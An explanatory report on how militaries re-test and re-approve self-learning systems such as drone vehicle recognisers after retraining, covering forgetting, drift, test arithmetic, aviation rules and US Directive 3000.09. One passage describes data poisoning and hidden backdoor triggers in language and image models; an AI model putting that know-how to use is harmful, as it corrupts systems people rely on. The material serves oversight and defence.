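# Re-validating self-learning military systems after an update

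## Self-learning military systems and how they are approved for use

Some military systems contain a part that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A common example is the software that picks out vehicles in a drone's camera images. Such a part is a self-learning component if it can change after the system enters service, either because people retrain it or because it adjusts itself. Armed forces test and approve one particular version of a system, so a later change can leave them using something they did not approve. Re-validation means gathering fresh evidence, after an update, that the system still does what its users need within its approved limits. An update is any change to a fielded system's software, its model or the model's learned numbers, whoever or whatever makes the change.

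The war in Ukraine shows why self-learning military systems need updates. In June 2026 Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, described Russian military vehicles painted in vivid patterns resembling First World War dazzle camouflage. Ukraine was using AI-assisted drones against Russian supply vehicles, and the stripes could confuse the software that recognises them. Todd Humphreys, quoted in the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explained that the paint pushes a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning that it no longer looks like the images the software learned from. Retraining the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles fixes this until the other side changes the paint.

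Suppose a unit gets through that cycle in one night. In the evening its drone flies over a column of striped trucks and fails to report them. Overnight, technicians pull the video, mark the trucks in it, add what other images they can find, retrain the recogniser and load the result. In the morning the drone takes off with the same hardware and a different recogniser. Nobody has yet shown that the new recogniser still detects plain green trucks, or that it ignores striped market awnings. Some soldiers are asking for almost this. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army, West, Keene and colleagues describe a drone whose recogniser is updated overnight to identify a new enemy uniform by morning. They want updates ideally within 24 to 48 hours of a new observation.

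### What a trained model is

A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For a vehicle recogniser, the input is an image and the output is a guess, such as "truck", with a confidence score. In supervised learning, one of the main training methods, people supply correctly labelled images. A training program runs the images through the model, measures how far the guesses are from the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The result is a file of numbers. No line in it describes a truck, so people have to run the model to find out how retraining has changed its behaviour.

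The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force, divides a model's life into training, inference (using the model on new data) and retraining when its performance in the field differs from what people expected. The committee describes good training data as sound, meaning that each example is a legitimate input, and complete, meaning that the examples cover the inputs the model could receive. Completeness is much harder to achieve. For example, a set of truck images with no striped trucks may have looked complete until someone painted stripes on a truck.

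Most such models are frozen between retrainings, meaning their parameters stay fixed until people release a new version. Processing new images does not change a frozen model, so it gives the same answer if it receives the same image again. It can still look adaptive because it responds to each new image and can follow a truck down a road. Public accounts of drones in combat mostly describe frozen models. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* noted in June 2025 that drones with machine-learning functions still depended on people to modify and train the model for new conditions.

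### Four ways a fielded model changes

The most orderly way to change a system is to release a new version on a schedule. The producer, meaning the company or public body that designs, trains or maintains the system or its model, retrains it centrally, tests it and releases it to the users. The US Navy's Project AMMO does roughly this for underwater drones that hunt mines, although an update may follow the appearance of a new mine rather than a fixed schedule. People retrain and release the model, so the drone does not teach itself. According to Verdict, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, found that the time for a model update fell from six months to a few days. An executive at Domino Data Lab, an AMMO contractor, said in Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* that drones trained on Russian mines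 in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year. That is a seller's forecast, but the Defense Innovation Unit's figure also shows much faster updates. AMMO has moved beyond experiment towards production. Verdict reported that five vendors were moving on to production contracts, and The Star's *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (2026) reported a further contract of up to $99.7 million for Domino.

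Electronic warfare, the contest over radio and radar signals, has had routine updates for longer. West and colleagues point out that aircraft already receive new mission data and threat libraries in or near the theatre of war, and that Australia has a joint unit to produce the files. However, a threat library is more like a catalogue of known signals than a trained model, so this practice is a better precedent for delivering updates quickly than for testing learned behaviour.

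When a model is retrained on data pooled from a fleet, one unit's encounter can change the model that every unit uses. Ukraine is the best-documented example. DroneXL (2026) reported that Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov was opening the country's battlefield data to partner companies, which can train models on the data while the ministry keeps control of them. According to Unmanned Airspace, the ministry's platforms hold data on Shahed attack drones, reconnaissance aircraft and other equipment, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. Target recognition on these drones is used in combat. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* put its average combat range at 1 km, up from 300 metres, and judged that the models need continuous real-world data as the enemy gets better at evading them. It is harder to establish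 which of the target-recognition models now in use were trained on the pooled data.

Retraining by the unit in the field is mostly experimental. In November 2025 the US Army's 4th Infantry Division spent a week training models to recognise old vehicles on a firing range, with AI companies helping on site (Breaking Defense, *‘That’s a tank’*, 2025). The recogniser could then flag a tank for a human to check before the division fired. It was good at identifying one target but could not yet tell several apart. The Army aims to let soldiers and developers fine-tune models "at the edge", meaning close to the fighting and on whatever computers are there (Heininger, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, 2025).

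AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, has run similar trials with drones. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) listed "live retraining at the edge of models in flight" among the firsts of an April 2023 trial in England. It is unclear from this phrase whether the computing was done on the aircraft or on the ground. A second trial was part of a US Army-led exercise in February and March 2024, which Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* identifies as Project Convergence Capstone 4. In that trial, a team of people retrained the models and loaded them onto the drones, according to The Engineer's *AUKUS demonstrates military autonomy and AI sensing systems*.

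West and colleagues recount a similar wartime story, in which Ukrainian soldiers and remote volunteers retrained a recogniser on images of new Russian camouflage in mid-2022 and patched drones in the field within days. They don't name the unit or the model. They also warn that units patching their own equipment may skip quality checks and end up with drones that no longer match one another.

The US Air Force's plans go beyond recognition. DefenseScoop's *Air Force provides more details about plans for ‘battle management’ of AI* describes a call to industry, amended in February 2024, for tools that would let operators retrain, test and load models quickly enough to keep up with a mission. Operators could also replace a combat drone's control policies, the learned rules that steer its manoeuvres, if the enemy was shooting down too many drones. In one scenario, an "AI Interface Officer" watches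 for drift, a growing mismatch between live data and training data, and an "AI Safety Officer" judges whether the risk of keeping the current model is too high. The call sought prototypes and experiments, so it shows what the Air Force intended to develop, not a system already in use.

In online learning, the fielded system changes its own parameters while in use, without a retraining team. The case for it is strongest in electronic warfare, where a receiver may pick up a signal that nobody has recorded and have milliseconds to respond. Haigh, a specialist in AI for such systems, argues that they cannot wait to learn until after the mission or until a human can supervise. An unfamiliar radar mode might prove lethal before anyone has observed it twice. Deep neural networks, the large models behind most image and signal recognition, cannot learn from one example during a mission, so the design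 in Haigh (2026, *Cognitive RF Systems*) splits the model. Engineers train the deep network before the mission and freeze it. Only a small final stage, which turns the network's output into a classification, retrains during the mission.

Haigh presents this as a vision to approach in small steps. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* likewise treats in-flight reprogramming as something the US Air Force has yet to create, and West and colleagues call adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology. On the public record, online learning in electronic warfare is experimental at most, though the field is secretive enough that a classified exception is possible.

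### The vocabulary of testing and approval

Formal definitions of verification and validation differ between countries and services, but the basic meanings are fairly stable. Verification checks a system against its written specification. If the drone's specification requires its recogniser to find nine in ten trucks in a set of daylight images, testers run the recogniser on those images and count the trucks it finds. Validation checks the system against what its users need. The same recogniser could pass verification and fail validation, because the brigade that receives it fights at dusk against striped trucks.

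Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, largely under controlled conditions, to find faults early and check the design against the specification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a near-final version in realistic terrain and weather, often with other soldiers playing the enemy. Much developmental testing is verification and much operational testing is validation, though the overlap is large. Follow-on testing continues after fielding. The National Academies committee credits these stages, together with long use, for aircrews' confidence in older aircraft systems, whose ways of failing and warning signs became well known.

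The committee wants testers of AI systems to measure the person and the machine together. One sign of success is that the pair does better than either alone. This is a demanding standard for a new system because, as the committee concedes, early versions of AI models often do worse than the non-AI systems they are meant to replace.

Certification is a formal statement by an authority that a system meets a named standard, such as one for airworthiness, explosives safety or cyber security. Each certificate covers only its own standard, so a report of faster approval may apply to only one of them. Joseph Welch, a US Army official, told Breaking Defense that bringing a new capability into the Army's accredited environment now takes days, down from nearly a year. He was referring to cyber security approval, which does not establish whether a recogniser can tell a tractor from a tank.

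An approval covers one baseline used within one set of approved limits. The baseline is the exact recorded version of the system, made up of its hardware, its software build and, for a learned component, the parameter file. The approved limits are the tasks, targets, places and conditions for which the system has been tested and an authority has cleared it. For the drone, these might be military trucks in open country, in daylight, with a human confirming every target. Overnight retraining produces a new parameter file, so the drone no longer matches the baseline, even if nothing else has changed.

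### Who does the work and who signs

This work involves five parties. The producer builds, trains and maintains the system or its model. The programme office is the government team that buys the system, writes the specification into the contract and keeps the record of the baseline. The test body plans and runs operational testing. It should be independent of the producer and the programme office, because both have an interest in the system passing. The commander decides whether and where to use the system in an operation. The operator runs the system and is usually the first to see it behave oddly.

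The steps from development to fielding are broadly as follows. Their names and order vary by country, some overlap, and urgent wartime programmes compress them.

| Step | What happens | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The service that will use the system sets out the tasks, targets and conditions | A senior officer of that service |
| Developmental testing | The producer and the programme office test the system against its specification | The producer, for what it delivers; the head of the programme office, that the system is ready for operational testing |
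| Certification and weapons review | Specialists examine safety and security; for a weapon, lawyers check that the state can use it lawfully | Each technical authority for its own standard; the responsible legal office for the weapons review |
| Operational testing | The test body observes operators using the system in realistic conditions | The head of the test body, who signs a report |
| Fielding decision | A senior procurement official weighs the report, the certificates and the known faults | That official, for a named baseline and its approved limits |
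| Use | The commander assigns the system to a mission and trained operators run it | The commander, through orders |

The test body's sign-off is usually advisory. The official who decides whether to field a system can accept one with known faults, perhaps by setting tighter limits on its use, and may have good reason to do so in wartime.

A scheduled new version fits this approval route fairly well, since the same producer and programme office can repeat the steps the change requires. Retraining on pooled data also fits if one organisation still controls the release. Retraining in the field is harder to fit, because the technicians who relabel the trucks at midnight are doing the producer's work, their own operators will use the result at dawn, and the test body is probably in another country.

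West and colleagues describe the effect in Australia. Emergency procurement routes exist, but a unit that finds a fault in a model has no standing process for making a limited change in the field, and it normally cannot alter the system without triggering a multi-stage certification process. The armed forces also have no uniformed trade for handling models. West and colleagues propose that the authorities agree in advance which kinds of model, inputs and mission settings a unit may change, give deployed specialists a simulated environment for testing, and deliver updates within 24 to 72 hours. They advocate faster adaptation but accept that nobody can guarantee the quality of such changes without formal structures.

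Online learning leaves no obvious point at which to approve a system, because its parameters can change several times during a flight. The National Academies committee calls continuous learning "particularly vexing for testing", since the system under test keeps changing. Haigh proposes testing the learning process instead of the finished model. An authority would then approve how a system may change, rather than each version of it.

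## Why an approval does not carry over to a system that has since changed

An approval covers only one baseline because a test measures only one version of a system. If testers show the drone's recogniser 1,000 pictures of trucks in spring and it finds 950 of the trucks, the 95% applies only to the parameter file that was running then, and overnight retraining replaces that file.

Engineers often apply a test result to something slightly different from what they tested. They don't repeat a truck's braking trials after fitting a new set of the same tyres, because they understand how tyres affect braking. They can extend results much less with learned models, even before an update. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists the reasons: the outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in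 the input, and depend on the training data in complex ways. Frequent configuration changes add to the difficulty.

### How a small change spreads through a model

A programmer who raises a drone's maximum altitude from 120 to 150 metres in conventional code can search for every place the program uses that number, list the functions affected and test them. This doesn't always work, because conventional programs also have hidden connections, but programmers can usually trace a written requirement to particular lines of code, and those lines back to the requirement.

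The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, relies on tracing a system's design back to its requirements. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, explains that machine learning prevents this. Designers normally derive detailed requirements from general ones and show that the detailed requirements together cover the general ones. In a neural network, the lowest level is thousands of weights used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace a given weight to a requirement.

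A toy recogniser shows the effect of retraining such a model. It scores each object on three features and reports a military truck if the total exceeds 1. A boxy outline adds 0.8, green paint adds 0.5 and stripes subtract 0.4, because the original training pictures showed stripes mostly on awnings. A striped truck that isn't green scores 0.4, so the recogniser misses it. Technicians then retrain it on one picture of that truck, which raises the weight of each feature in the picture by 0.4. The outline now adds 1.2 and stripes add nothing.

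| Object | Features | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green truck | Boxy outline, green paint | 1.3 (reported) | 1.7 (reported) |
| Striped truck | Boxy outline, stripes | 0.4 (missed) | 1.2 (reported) |
| Striped awning | Half-boxy outline, stripes | 0.0 (ignored) | 0.6 (ignored) |
| White civilian van | Boxy outline | 0.8 (ignored) | 1.2 (reported as military) |

The update corrected the error on the striped truck without affecting the green one. The striped awning, which a careful technician would have worried about, is still below the threshold. But the system now gets the white van wrong, although the van has no stripes and did not appear in the new data. This happened because the van shares one weight with the striped truck, and the update changed that weight.

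Anyone can find this fault on paper in a model with three weights, but computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense, and most of those have no straightforward meaning. Freezing the model doesn't make it easy to interpret either. In the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), a network with fixed weights counts as deterministic because the same input always gives the same output, but its output for a new input can still be unpredictable. People therefore have to test for side effects, which requires them to think of cases like the white van beforehand.

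### What can go wrong after approval

Retraining can erase old abilities, a problem usually called catastrophic forgetting. A training program reduces the error on the pictures it receives and does nothing to protect performance on others. If an overnight batch contains only striped trucks, training can overwrite the parameters that recognised green ones. Each adjustment may be small, but thousands of them in the same direction add up to a large change.

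Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, measured an extreme case of forgetting. They taught a network the ten handwritten digits two at a time, without showing it earlier digits again, and then tested it on all ten. It got about 20% right, roughly the score of a network that knew only the last pair. A network trained on all the digits together got about 98%. A light overnight retraining should do less damage, and mixing old pictures into the new batch helps a great deal. But a unit in the field may not have the old pictures, which often belong to the producer. An improved average can also hide negative flips, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

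Drift, the growing mismatch between live data and training data, makes an approval less reliable even when the model has not changed. The inputs may change, as when a crew paints its truck, or the right answer for the same input may change. For example, if the enemy begins moving ammunition in white civilian vans, a recogniser that correctly ignored white vans in March may be wrong to ignore some of them in April, and better image quality would not correct the error.

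Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) measured drift using *Wild-Time*, a set of five collections of dated material that includes satellite images and news headlines. Models trained on earlier years performed 20% worse on average when tested on later years than when tested on material from the training period. Nobody was trying to fool these models, so an adaptive enemy could well cause a larger drop. A change of location can also reduce performance. In *Validation for AI and Autonomous Systems*, a presentation to the Pentagon's research office, Sitterle, Collopy and Petrillo (2019) warned that training in one theatre often doesn't transfer to another. They offered no measurements, but the concern is reasonable for a recogniser trained on Baltic forest and sent to a desert.

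A system's own actions can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose planners send the drone wherever it found trucks last week. It brings back more pictures of those roads, technicians retrain the recogniser on them, and the recogniser improves there but learns nothing about other roads. The distortion is worse if people review only the objects that the drone flagged, because the trucks it missed never enter the training set as misses, and the records show few misses.

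In the best-known analysis of such a loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) modelled software that sends patrols to districts according to the crime that earlier patrols discovered. They proved that in a simple version of the model with two districts, the software ends up sending practically every patrol to the district with more crime, even if the difference is slight. The result is mathematical and supported by simulations, but comparable measurements from a fielded military system don't seem to be public. In principle, the remedy is to send some flights where the system doesn't expect to find anything.

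An enemy can also influence training through data poisoning, which means planting examples that teach a model to make a chosen error. Military field data are unusually vulnerable because the enemy controls what its vehicles look like and where it parks them. A poisoned model can behave normally in every ordinary test and fail only when a particular pattern, called a trigger, appears.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a trigger in language models with only 250 malicious documents. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models had larger training sets. These models processed text, so the figure of 250 shouldn't be assumed to hold for a vehicle recogniser. For images, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed in *BadNets* that a trigger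 planted in a street-sign recogniser could survive later retraining for another task. When the trigger was present, the retrained model's accuracy fell by 25% on average. An overnight update with clean data therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is free of triggers planted earlier. Screening the data before training is the obvious defence, but Sitterle and colleagues doubted that anyone could do it well in the field.

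The last problem appears when several copies of a system learn separately. Suppose twenty drones leave the depot with identical parameter files. If each drone learns from its own flights, or each unit retrains its own drones, there may be twenty different files after a month, because one drone has flown over snow, for example, while another has flown only over orchards. An operator who borrows a drone from another unit can't rely on experience with their own, and an investigator who wants to reproduce an accident needs the exact file that was on that aircraft at the time.

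Merging the copies doesn't reliably solve this. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained copies of a model on separate devices, then averaged their parameters into one shared model. When each device had data on only one class of object, the shared model's accuracy fell by up to about 55%, which they traced to how far the copies' parameters had moved apart. Real units would encounter more variety than that, so this is again close to a worst case. Even if merging preserves accuracy, the merged model is another version that nobody has tested.

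### The arithmetic of testing again

Testers could evaluate every version from scratch. How much testing this takes depends on how rare a failure they want to rule out.

Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of its trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n trials in a row go well is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. If p is 1 in 100, a clean run of 100 trials has a 37% chance of happening, which makes it weak evidence that the rate is any better. Testers who want 95% confidence need a run so long that a system failing at rate p would get through it at most 5% of the time:

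(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For small p, the answer is close to 3/p, which makes it easy to check a test plan mentally.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | Trials a year with monthly updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3,588 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 35,940 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 359,472 |

The middle row comes to about 98 trials a day, every day of the year. A computer can easily run a recogniser on that many stored pictures, provided someone has collected and labelled them, but most live flight programmes can't carry out that many trials. If twenty copies have diverged, testing each of them once at the 1-in-1,000 level takes 59,900 trials in total.

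These figures are minimums because they allow no failures. If the testers plan to accept one failure, ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 473 trials instead of 299. Requiring a clean run also means rejecting some good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. The chance of approving a poor system, meanwhile, grows if a producer keeps retraining and retesting until a version passes. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of a clean run, and after fourteen equally poor versions, it is more likely than not that at least one has passed.

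The formula also rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The trials must be independent. Three hundred frames from one video of one truck are much closer to one trial than to 300.
- They must resemble the conditions of use. A clean run in daylight supports no claim about dusk. If the users want a separate 1-in-100 claim for each of ten conditions, they need 2,990 trials.
- Someone must be able to recognise a failure when it happens, which is hard if nobody knows what was really under the trees.
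- The system must stay the same throughout. One that learns between the first trial and the last has no single failure rate to estimate.

Repeating every test each month would also be wasteful, because some earlier evidence is still valid. Test results for the battery, radio or airframe still hold if the update didn't change those parts or how they work. Someone has to check for indirect effects, since a recogniser that now keeps the processor constantly busy may drain the battery sooner. If a system uses separate models for day and night and only the night model has changed, the day model's results can also still hold, as long as the part that chooses between them is the same.

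A retrained model needs new scores, but testers can reuse the old test material. They can run the same labelled pictures through both versions and compare the answers one by one, which usually takes fewer trials than measuring the new version alone. The pictures have to stay out of the training set, and testers should replace some of them from time to time, because a producer who sees the same test every month will start to train for it, perhaps without meaning to. Adding last month's 2,995 clean trials to this month's total is much harder to justify, because it assumes that the two versions behave alike, which is what the testers are trying to find out.

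### How civil aviation regulators treat learning

Civil aviation has the most developed public rules on this problem. The FAA calls frozen models "learned" AI and systems with online learning "learning" AI. For a frozen model, safety assurance takes place during design, and the manufacturer then monitors the model in service. The manufacturer may collect operational data and train a new version, but each new version must go through safety assurance again. The FAA accepts that this limits how often manufacturers can update a model, and it wants assurance methods proportionate to the revision.

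No one can qualify every version of a system that uses online learning, so the FAA, much like Haigh, concludes that assurance would have to cover the learning process itself or take place during operation. It regards such systems as a research topic and suggests that they may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification. It worries that a system may learn something inaccurate, or something that doesn't generalise, and become less safe than it was when approved.

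EASA takes a similar but firmer position. Its 2023 roadmap called real-time learning in operation "incompatible with current certification processes" and proposed strongly limiting it in safety-related systems. In November 2025 the agency published draft rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that online learning "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Systems would learn offline, and updates would go through a controlled and documented process. The rules are still a proposal, and EASA plans a second one to connect them to existing aviation law.

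Frozen models face restrictions too. Aviation engineers give each function an assurance level according to how bad its failure could be, from A for catastrophic down to E for no effect on safety. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, at first excludes models trained on labelled data from the two most critical levels, A and B. It limits models trained on unlabelled data to level D, where failures have minor effects, or lower. EASA attributes these limits to a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet the hardest objectives.

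The same guidance introduces "learning assurance", which means planned work to show that errors in the learning process have been found and corrected, and that the model handles data it hasn't seen. An approval of this kind rests on the data set and training process as well as the finished model. EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" that produced it. So when technicians add a night's worth of data on striped trucks and retrain, they change both the model and part of the evidence for its approval.

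The hardware matters as well. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes an industry standard then in preparation, ED-324/ARP6983, which asks engineers to design and validate the model first, then implement it and verify it on the target hardware. A drone's small processor may need a compressed copy of a model trained on a larger machine. Testing the original on a laptop would not verify that copy on the drone's processor.

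*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a mismatch between machine learning, which proceeds by repeated trial, and aviation standards that require fixed stages of development, with documents at each stage. It cites a review that found no single certification method sufficient at every level of criticality. Researchers have proposed more flexible processes that would still be compatible with existing requirements.

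Armed forces don't have to follow civil rules in combat, and there is a good reason they might not want to adopt them in full. The FAA expects the developer of a frozen model to consider, at the start, the range of conditions the model will meet over its life. That is demanding but possible for a runway camera, because runways, unlike enemies, don't change their appearance to avoid detection.

### The risk of refusing updates

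Keeping the version that passed can be more dangerous than updating it, though a cautious official may prefer to avoid the new risks and expensive testing that come with each update. A model that is never updated becomes outdated, and in war this happens because an adversary is working to defeat it. The National Academies committee wants the cycle of retraining, evaluation and redeployment to continue for as long as the model is in use.

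The case for updating rests on safety as well as speed, because an approved system can become unreliable when conditions change. Suppose the recogniser was approved after tests on plain green trucks, and most trucks at the front now have stripes. The old parameter file still matches the baseline, but conditions are now outside those tested. The old model is known to fail on the new paint, while the retrained model's faults are still unknown. There is no valid evidence for using either model for today's task, and the old one's approval certificate can make it look safer than it is.

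The two kinds of error are not equally serious. If the old model misses a striped truck, its supplies get through and soldiers may die as a result. If the new model reports a white van as a military truck, the people in the van may die. A commander could reasonably accept an early update for a drone that only suggests where a human should look, but refuse the same update for one that attacks what it recognises. Other options include taking the drone off the task, requiring a second sensor to agree, or fitting a run-time monitor that overrides the model when it leaves set bounds.

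Much depends on whether testers can gather evidence faster than the enemy can change. A unit with enough varied, labelled material for 300 independent trials a night can rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 by the first morning, but needs ten nights to rule out 1 in 1,000. If the enemy repaints its trucks every two weeks, a version tested for ten nights is useful for only four days. If the enemy repaints every week, that version is out of date before the tests end, and the unit has to choose between weaker evidence and a narrower task for the drone.

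## Deciding whether a change needs new testing, approval or legal review

Someone has to judge how large a change is before anyone plans the tests. A unit that needs ten nights to test a new recogniser would waste its time using any of them on a corrected label on the operator's screen, but it would be reckless to let a drone attack a new kind of vehicle after a few hundred test pictures. Official rules cover part of this judgement, and the people who run each programme decide the rest.

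### Sorting an update into four classes

A simple procedure puts each update into one of four classes. Whoever does the sorting asks these questions in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Does the update extend the tasks, targets, places or conditions of use, or take a decision away from a human? If so, it is a change outside the approval.
2. Does it add an operating state, meaning a condition or mode such as searching, tracking or engaging? Does it alter what the system may do in a state, or how it can move between states? If so, it brings a new or revised operating state.
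3. Could it alter the system's output for any input? If so, it is a change within approved limits.
4. If every answer is no, the update brings no change in behaviour.

The most serious question comes first, so an update that fits several classes goes into the most serious one.

| Class | Example for a drone | Evidence | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in behaviour | A corrected label on a maintenance screen | A list of every changed file, an identical parameter file and identical outputs in regression tests | The programme office | An entry in the record of the baseline |
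| Change within approved limits | A recogniser retrained on striped trucks, for the same task | A comparison with the last fully tested version in every approved condition | The programme office proposes and the test body confirms | Re-validation of whatever the change could affect |
| New or revised operating state | A new mode in which the drone keeps following a truck after losing its radio link | Lists of the states, and of the permitted moves between them, before and after | The test body | Tests of the new state, and possibly of the whole system |
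| Change outside the approval | An attack drone that no longer waits for a human to confirm the target | A comparison of the update with the written limits | The official who approved fielding, with the legal office | A new approval and a weapons review before use |

A regression test, which appears in the table, checks whether an update has broken something that worked before. Even if a retrained model passes one and its average score is unchanged, it doesn't belong in the lowest class, because its parameter file has changed. Two models with the same average score can also make different errors. If the old recogniser misses 50 trucks out of 1,000 and the new one misses 50 different trucks, both score 95%, but they disagree about 100 trucks.

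The size of the edit is also a poor guide. Suppose a drone reports a truck only when the recogniser's confidence is at least 0.9, and a technician lowers that threshold to 0.7. The model is the same and only one number in a settings file has changed, but the drone may now report many more vehicles, including civilian ones.

The programme office should usually classify updates first, since it keeps the record of the baseline. It needs the producer to supply the list of changed files, the data added and the reason for the update. The test body should be able to move an update into a more serious class. An update should stay in the more serious class until there is evidence for a less serious one, so that a programme in a hurry doesn't benefit from failing to look for that evidence.

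### How the sorting goes wrong

Small updates can add up. Suppose a programme skips new testing whenever an update alters no more than 1% of the recogniser's answers on a fixed set of 1,000 pictures. Twelve monthly updates could each alter ten answers without triggering new tests. If the only answers are "truck" and "no truck" and the alterations fall at random, about 108 answers will differ from the tested version's after a year. A programme can prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully tested version and limiting the total difference. With a total limit of 3%, the fourth of these updates would normally trigger new tests.

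A percentage can also hide a change concentrated in one category. If the 1,000 pictures include 20 white vans and the ten altered answers are all new mistakes about vans, the recogniser now gets at least half the vans wrong. The programme needs separate limits for the errors that matter most.

A producer that classifies its own change has an interest in choosing the milder class, because new tests delay delivery and may reveal faults. But it also knows the most about the change, so the programme office can't ignore its account. The test body could guard against misclassification by rechecking a random sample of the producer's decisions. If it rechecks one in five, and its check reliably exposes a wrong class, a producer that misclassifies ten updates has an 89% chance of being caught at least once. Units that retrain their own drones have the same conflict of interest, and it is probably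 stronger because their soldiers may die waiting for the update.

Splitting a change across updates can also hide it. For example, one update might train an attack drone to recognise buses, supposedly just to label them on a map. A later update might let the drone's attack mode target any vehicle the recogniser can label. Each update looks modest to someone who reads only its description, but together they allow the drone to attack buses.

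If the approved limits are too broad, almost no change will fall outside them. For example, a recogniser approved for "military vehicles in all conditions" could be moved from open farmland to a crowded city without exceeding its limits. An approval needs limits specific enough that a later reader can tell when an update has exceeded them. Drift can occur without an update to classify, so monitoring must also be able to trigger the procedure.

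### The American rules on testing after a change

The main American rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed platforms, so a drone that only reports trucks is exempt even if it uses the same recogniser as an attack drone that is covered.

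Section 3.c deals with changes after initial operational test and evaluation, the main round of operational testing before full fielding. It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it has these parts:

- Any further change must go through appropriate verification, validation and testing, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded".
- Testers must use the department's best available methods on the software, with automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.
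- This testing must identify new operating states and other relevant changes.
- Each new or revised operating state then needs additional testing suited to it.
- Changes to the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require operational testing of the whole system again.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's chief operational tester, directs the work on new states and on the matrix. The director's discretion matters because terms such as "appropriate" are open to interpretation and the glossary does not define "critical safety feature".

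Suppose an attack drone has three states: searching, tracking and engaging. It can move from tracking to engaging only after a human confirms the target. An update then lets it go straight from searching to engaging when the recogniser's confidence score is very high. This adds a move to the matrix of permitted moves but leaves the three states unchanged. Testing each state separately could miss that the drone can now skip human confirmation, so it is sensible to allow for a whole-system test.

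This scheme is harder to apply to retraining. A retrained recogniser may add no states or permitted moves, yet send the drone from searching to tracking ten times as often. The matrix would stay the same, because it covers only which moves the system can make. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". One could argue that retraining revises such a state, but the definition could also include the battery level, so it is hard to use for sorting changes. The opening rule of section 3.c is the safer basis for testing a retrained model, because it covers any change.

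The directive also requires weapons to be easy to update. Testers must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data, and senior officials must verify before fielding that this can be done fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Section 3.c then requires testing each time someone reprograms a weapon this way.

### When American officials must review a weapon again

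Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

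A modified version needs both reviews again if it "substantially differs" from the approved one in any of five respects, so that it falls outside what the officials approved. The five are the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. A large technical difference isn't enough by itself if the earlier approval already allowed for it. The directive contains no worked examples, but for an autonomous drone approved to attack military trucks in open country, plausible readings would be:

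| What may differ | Probably still covered | Probably needs new senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | The same recogniser, retrained on more pictures of approved targets | A different method that picks targets by how they move |
| Missions | Another supply column on a similar road | Attacks close to friendly troops |
| Environments | Another area of open country | A town |
| Targets | A new version of an approved truck | Buses carrying soldiers |
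| Countermeasures | A paint pattern similar to those in the tests | Decoys of a kind that nobody considered at approval |

In the countermeasures row, new enemy paint doesn't trigger senior review if the weapon stays the same, because the rule applies to modified versions of a weapon. Retraining the weapon to deal with the paint may require review. A programme manager could therefore avoid the review by leaving an outdated recogniser alone, although the duty to monitor changes in the environment would still apply.

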